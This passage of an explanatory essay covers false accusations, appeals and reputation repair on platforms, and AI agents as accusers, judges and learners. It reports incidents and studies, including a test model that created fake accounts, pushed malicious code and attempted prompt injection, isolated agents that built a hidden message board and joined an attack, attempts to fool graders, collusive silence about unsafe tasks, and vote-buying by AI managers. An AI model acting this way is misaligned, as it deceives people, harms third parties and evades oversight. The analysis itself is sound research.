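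Users in the EU can also take disputes to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre sided with the user in 88% of them, but most of these were default decisions, which it makes when a platform fails to supply the disputed content. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

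The centre disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed and with 63% of the decisions to leave reported content online. Honest accusers therefore have reason to appeal too, and 39% of eligible disputes came from people who wanted a platform to remove something.

Suspended users fared worst. More than 5,000 of their requests were eligible, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 cases. The centre overturned 35% of those suspensions. Its decisions aren't binding, so a user who wins may stay suspended.

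Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide. An innocent seller who normally makes ten sales a day would lose 650 sales if suspended for that long, even if the appeal succeeded. Waiting for the outcome before suspending anyone would protect that seller, but a cheat with the same daily sales could reach 650 more customers in the meantime.

A platform could choose between these risks according to the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 sellers, a single report meant a 29% chance of guilt, while two independent reports meant 94%. The platform might reasonably withhold the penalty after one report and suspend the seller after two, but an attacker with two convincing accounts could exploit this rule.

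### Restoring a reputation

Winning an appeal doesn't automatically correct the target's record. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, and Appeals Centre Europe found the content broke no rule. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and delete the strike against the account, which TikTok did. If the strike had remained, the user might have faced a harsher penalty for the next offence.

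A reputation score needs the same treatment. Under CARP, a seller's reputation recovers by a fixed fraction of the missing amount in each round without a penalty. If that fraction is 10%, a seller who has lost a star to false complaints takes about seven rounds to regain half of it. Gradual recovery is reasonable for a reformed cheat, but an innocent seller should get the whole star back as soon as the platform confirms that the complaints were false.

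Onlookers are harder to correct, because customers who saw a one-star rating and went elsewhere may never return to see the corrected score. A platform could notify people who viewed the page during the attack, but this would also tell some of them about an accusation they had missed.

Artificial learners should be easier to correct, because a designer can delete the false examples and retrain the learners. In the berry-game example, deleting the attacker's 120 false zaps would bring the punishment rate for green planters back to 1%, below the threshold. But if the false rule had already spread, the data would also contain zaps from agents who had learned it. Those agents weren't lying, so a search for false accusations would miss their zaps, and enough might remain to teach the rule again.

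## When AI systems accuse, judge and learn

An AI system can file an accusation, decide whether it is true, or change its behaviour after reading the verdict, and copies of one model may do all three. AI agents already rate one another on public registries such as ERC-8004, but many of the reviewers there are probably fake.

### Cheaper complaints

Language models can write a hundred complaints that don't look alike. In the Agent Bazaar simulation, one dishonest party gave each of its identities a different writing style, so a platform that looked for repeated wording would not have linked them.

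Lower writing costs matter most for small attacks. In the earlier example, a liar with a 30% chance of gaining $100 expected $30, so cutting the cost of a complaint from $1 to one cent would hardly affect the decision. If the gain were only $2, the liar would expect 60 cents, which covers a cost of one cent but not $1. Unless the platform fines liars, cheaper text makes it worthwhile to attack people who previously weren't worth the cost of a complaint.

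AI agents can also help honest customers complain. Few people would spend half an hour documenting a $10 loss, but an agent could find the order record and write the complaint for them. Platforms should therefore expect more complaints, both honest and false. A rule that suspends sellers after a fixed number of complaints would then suspend more innocent sellers, even if the share of false complaints stayed the same.

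### Fake accounts in a security test

An AI agent may invent supporters without anyone asking it to. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models. The model then made fake accounts to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

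The fake accounts were meant to win approval for a change, not to accuse anyone. But an agent that can invent several supporters could presumably also invent several witnesses against a rival.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

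AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 separate actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Fake identities can therefore outlast the agent that created them, which would make it harder to work out who was behind a complaint.

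It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed it was dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

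Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which called for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" and noted that AISI had disabled safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models.

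Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models noticing that they were in a test. If the models behaved better only because they noticed the test, they might not do so in a real marketplace.

### Witnesses that stay silent

AI agents can also fail to accuse when they should. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during security tests found a way to use an internal system as a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents refused to take part. But in the transcripts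 it reviewed, the evaluation organisation METR found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

In the other case, 100 agents worked together on mathematical proofs. Some complained about fraudulent proofs, but nobody monitored the complaints channel, so the fraud continued.

Casheekar and Tangirala study a situation in which training rewards silence. A team of agents earns a shared reward for every completed task, safe or unsafe. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the whole team then loses the reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. The team has learned to keep quiet before the audits begin, and the researchers ask whether further training will teach it to report.

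Suppose that every unsafe task has *k* witnesses and that all agents share one policy, the learned rule that chooses their actions. Each agent stays silent with probability *p* and decides independently of the others. The team's average reward is:

*J*(*p*) = *Bp*ᵏ − *Dp*

*B* is the total reward for completing all the unsafe tasks. A task goes ahead only if all *k* witnesses stay silent, which happens with probability *p*ᵏ. *D* is what the agents would expect to pay, mainly in fines, if they all stayed silent. An agent pays only when it stays silent, so the expected cost is *Dp*.

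If the agents always report, the team earns zero. If they never report, it earns *B* − *D*. Reporting therefore pays more whenever *D* is larger than *B*. But the learning algorithm changes *p* in small steps, and it moves in whichever direction improves the reward from where the team is now. With *B* = 1, *D* = 1.5 and *k* = 4, the rewards are:

| Chance that each agent stays silent | Team's average reward |
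|---|---|
| 100% | −0.50 |
| 90% | −0.69 |
| 72% | −0.81 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 20% | −0.30 |
| 0% | 0 |

A silent team does worse if it starts to report a little. When each agent reports 10% of the time, the chance that a task goes ahead falls from 100% to 66%, because a single report from any of the four witnesses stops it. The expected fines fall by only 10%. The team loses 0.34 in rewards and saves 0.15 in fines, so training pushes it back towards silence. It would gain 0.5 if it could switch directly to reporting everything.

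The turning point comes where the slope of *J* is zero:

*p*\* = (*D* / *kB*)^(1/(*k* − 1))

In the example, this threshold is the cube root of 1.5/4, or about 0.72. A team that is silent more than 72% of the time learns to always be silent, and a team below that level learns to report. To make reporting attractive to a completely silent team, *D* must exceed *kB*, which is 4 in this example. Fines may therefore be large enough to make reporting the better policy but far too small for a silent team to learn to report.

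Extra witnesses create more chances to catch an unsafe task once agents have started reporting, but they also raise the fines needed to get a silent team to start. Agents can stay silent without agreeing to cover anything up, so a platform that searched their messages for evidence of a conspiracy might find none.

### Getting a silent team to report

The problem disappears if the agents decide jointly, so that they all report or all stay silent. The average reward is then (*B* − *D*)*p*, and every step towards reporting raises it whenever *D* exceeds *B*. Another option is to give the witnesses of each task different policies. One group can then learn to report first, which stops some tasks and leaves the other groups with less to gain from silence.

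Casheekar and Tangirala tested these ideas on small neural networks, using 24 arrangements of 64 agents and 128 tasks. Half of the situations were unsafe and half were legitimate. A run succeeded if the agents completed fewer than 1% of the unsafe tasks and at least 90% of the legitimate ones. All the runs in this table had the same audit budget:

| How the agents made decisions | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs out of 48 |
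|---|---|---|
| One policy, separate decisions | 99.99% | 0 |
| One policy, one joint decision | Less than 0.01% | 48 |
| Different policies for witnesses of the same task | 51% | 9 |
| Groups of the same sizes, with agents shuffled | 85% | 0 |

Separating the witnesses helped, but most of those runs still failed. The advantage of separation over shuffled groups also shrank from 34 percentage points to 5 when the researchers designed the audits for each grouping and doubled the budget. In a second set of tests with equal budgets, the agents completed 57% of unsafe tasks when the researchers used their theory to choose which agents to audit, compared with 99.6% under an older approach.

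The joint decision worked so well partly because each situation contained only safe tasks or only unsafe ones. If a situation had mixed the two, a team that had to make a single decision would have either stopped safe tasks or allowed unsafe ones.

Strong pressure to report also caused false alarms. In one test, the researchers restarted the networks at 95% silence and quadrupled the audit budget. The agents stopped almost all unsafe tasks, but in all 96 runs with four witnesses per task they also stopped almost all legitimate ones. The 96 runs with eight witnesses succeeded, and Casheekar and Tangirala couldn't identify why. The game fines agents for staying silent about unsafe work but not for reporting legitimate work, so a designer who copied it might end up with agents that accuse everyone.

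### Judges that make the same mistakes

Human moderators often disagree, whereas copies of one model that read the same complaint tend to reach the same verdict. Suppose a false complaint has a 10% chance of fooling a judge, and a rival sends it to 20 platforms. If the platforms use human moderators whose mistakes are independent, an average of two will accept it. If they all use the same model, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 will accept it and a 90% chance that none will.

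Shared mistakes therefore don't increase the average number of wrongful penalties on their own. They become much more dangerous when an attacker can practise. If one draft in ten fools the model, an attacker who tries 22 drafts has a 90% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every platform. A draft that fooled one independent human moderator would still have only a 10% chance of fooling the next. Real judges fall between these two cases, since models can give different answers to the same question and people share prejudices.

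Copies of the same model also give poor second opinions. If three independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three identical copies make the same mistakes, so their majority is still wrong 10% of the time. A seller who loses because a model believed a false complaint will probably lose again if a copy reviews the same evidence on appeal, so appeals should go to a person or a substantially different model.

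An AI judge also has to read text that an interested party wrote. In the AISI test, an agent tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them, a technique called prompt injection. Someone could hide similar instructions in a complaint. The OpenAI agents on the message board also looked for ways to fool the software that graded their work. Both cases show that agents will try to manipulate automated judges, but they don't show how often the agents would succeed.

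A platform could reduce this risk by having one model extract the checkable facts, such as the order number and delivery date, and a separate program compare them with the platform's records without seeing the original text. This would work badly for complaints that don't fit a form. A formula such as CARP only counts complaints, so their wording can't affect its result, but it also treats a detailed complaint and an empty one the same.

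The accused can mislead a judge too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like those Mythos 5 gave could make AI systems harder to monitor. A judge that read the model's reasoning might accept its claim that the targets were simulated and decide not to punish it.

### What AI judges could do better

The main argument for AI judges is that they could investigate claims that platforms now barely check. Google received 930,825 defamation notices about Maps from the EU in half a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 155 full-time staff, which seems affordable for a company of its size, but ten minutes isn't long enough to establish whether a customer's story is true. Two hours per notice would take almost 1,900 people. An AI system could compare receipts, photographs and messages in every case, and check the accuser's claims as closely as the target's.

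Even an imperfect investigation could help a lot. In the earlier example of 10,000 sellers, customers filed 80 true reports and 198 false ones, so only 29% of the reported sellers were guilty. Suppose an AI judge upholds 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. It would penalise 72 guilty sellers and about 20 innocent ones, so 78% of the penalised sellers would be guilty.

If an attacker finds wording that always convinces the judge and uses it against 200 other innocent sellers, the share of guilty sellers among those penalised falls to 25%, lower than before the investigation. How much an AI judge helps therefore depends on how quickly the platform notices that someone has found a weakness.

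The model's consistency makes such mistakes easier to repair. Once the platform understands how a complaint fooled the model, it can search for similar cases and reopen them. Mistakes by hundreds of moderators would have less in common.

Speed can also help the innocent. If an AI system could investigate in an hour, rather than the 65 days Appeals Centre Europe took on average, a platform could wait for the result before deciding whether to suspend a seller.

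### Giving a language model the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as enforcers. Groups of five agents played a public goods game, with each agent choosing how many of 20 tokens to contribute in every round. In some groups, one agent was a manager that could see everyone's contributions and spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment. Each token spent took three from the target.

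In the headline result, Grok 3 contributed something in only 16% of cases without a manager but in every case with one. However, the groups with managers could also exchange messages, unlike the baseline groups. In a separate test without managers, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the messages.

A fairer comparison used groups that mixed five different models and could always exchange messages. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, but made almost no difference in the one mix without it. An AI manager seems to help mainly when a group contains members who would otherwise cheat.

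Managers also used their position for their own gain. Agents elected the manager every five rounds and could send private messages before the vote. When the job paid a salary of five tokens per round, five of the six models, all but GPT-4o, offered private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. Without a salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen did. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own earnings, so the deals aren't surprising, but they would distort a public record of rewards and punishments.

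Elections rarely corrected bad management. Groups of one model never replaced their first elected manager, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48 elections. The votes against the manager usually went to several candidates.

Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and report averages without estimates of uncertainty. They also used GPT-4o Mini to help decide whether agents had broken their promises, and they warn that it might have favoured GPT-4o, a model from the same family. An AI judge on a real platform could have a similar bias when one of the parties is a related model.

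### Models that punishment didn't improve

As learners, language models may respond to punishment quite differently from people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with students in 16 cities. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each figure below is the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in the last of ten rounds:

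| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| People in earlier experiments | 3.0 | 15.2 |

Punishment raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of every model. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because people's contributions had fallen to 3 tokens without punishment and had plenty of room to rise, while the 7-billion-parameter model could have gained at most 4.4 tokens. Even so, no model contributed as much as people did when punishment was available.

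One likely reason is that the models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell slightly. These patterns changed with the wording of the instructions, so Teo treats them as tentative.

The models' punishments didn't seem to be retaliation. The punishment an agent received in one round was only weakly correlated with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12). In some models, the tendency to punish high contributors appeared in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Fear of retaliation might therefore be a smaller problem among such agents than among eBay traders. But an agent could still retaliate if its owner told it to deter complaints.

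Teo tested only one older family of models. The software also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the models may have punished more than it recorded. A similar fault would cause errors in Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers, because they treat every decision not to punish as approval.

The agents saw their own history and the other players' contributions, but not the punishments other players received. The experiment is therefore evidence about punishment itself and can't show whether making punishment public would have helped.

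### Models that could choose whether to have sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) made sanctions public in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group with no sanctions. All agents saw each agent's contribution and the sanctions it had received, but the software changed the agents' identifiers every round, so an agent could learn which behaviour attracted punishment but not which agents to avoid.

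| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments for every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 93% by the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |

The last two are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models generally cooperated less than the others. o1-mini often avoided sanctions and kept its tokens, on the stated grounds that this would earn it the most. But o3-mini on its medium setting chose sanctions every time and still contributed only about half of its tokens, so choosing sanctions doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two of the reasoning models had only one run each,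 and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Llama matched people's contributions with very little punishment. Teo's models couldn't give rewards, which may partly explain why they did so badly, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

A group that prefers rewards to punishments could be easier to mislead, because when agents rarely punish anyone, a few false sanctions are enough to change what Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers learn. A designer could reduce this risk by including rewards in the training data. An attacker would then have to outweigh the praise for a behaviour as well as the lack of punishment.

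### When a public sanction teaches the offence

Other agents can learn from a published sanction that an offence is possible, and some might copy the offence. Agents can pick up methods from what others leave in public. In the test that UK AISI reported, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had described on GitHub. But nobody had punished the earlier agent, so the case doesn't show how agents would respond to a published sanction.

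A notice that also described a fine or suspension might discourage them. But in NormGym, language models learned much less from seeing others punished than from being punished themselves. Such agents might learn a cheat from a public record more readily than the rule against it.

Publishing then makes more sense for common offences than for new tricks. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 agents use a cheat, and the platform shows everyone a notice describing it and the penalty. Even if all 20 stop, cheating will increase if more than about 2% of the other 980 agents copy it. If 500 agents already use the cheat, the notice reduces cheating as long as the share of them who stop is larger than the share of the other 500 who start.

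Hiding sanctions completely has drawbacks too. Seyedin and colleagues compared public punishment, where everyone could see the sanction and the manager's reasons, with anonymous punishment that only the target noticed. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke their promises about contributions when punishment was public. When it was anonymous, they broke them in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of the messages that contained a promise. DeepSeek V3 kept all its promises in both conditions, and Qwen broke more than 21% of its promises in each. The increases are small and could be noise, but they are a reason not to keep all punishment secret.

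A platform could publish the rule, the penalty and the reason for the decision but leave out the details that would let another agent repeat the offence. Human investigators would still need access to the full record, because onlookers who see only a summary can't check whether the accusation was true.

The same precaution should apply to accusations that nobody has checked yet. Otherwise, an attacker could spread a cheat by falsely accusing a rival of it and describing exactly how it works. The other agents would still know how to cheat even if the rival was later cleared.
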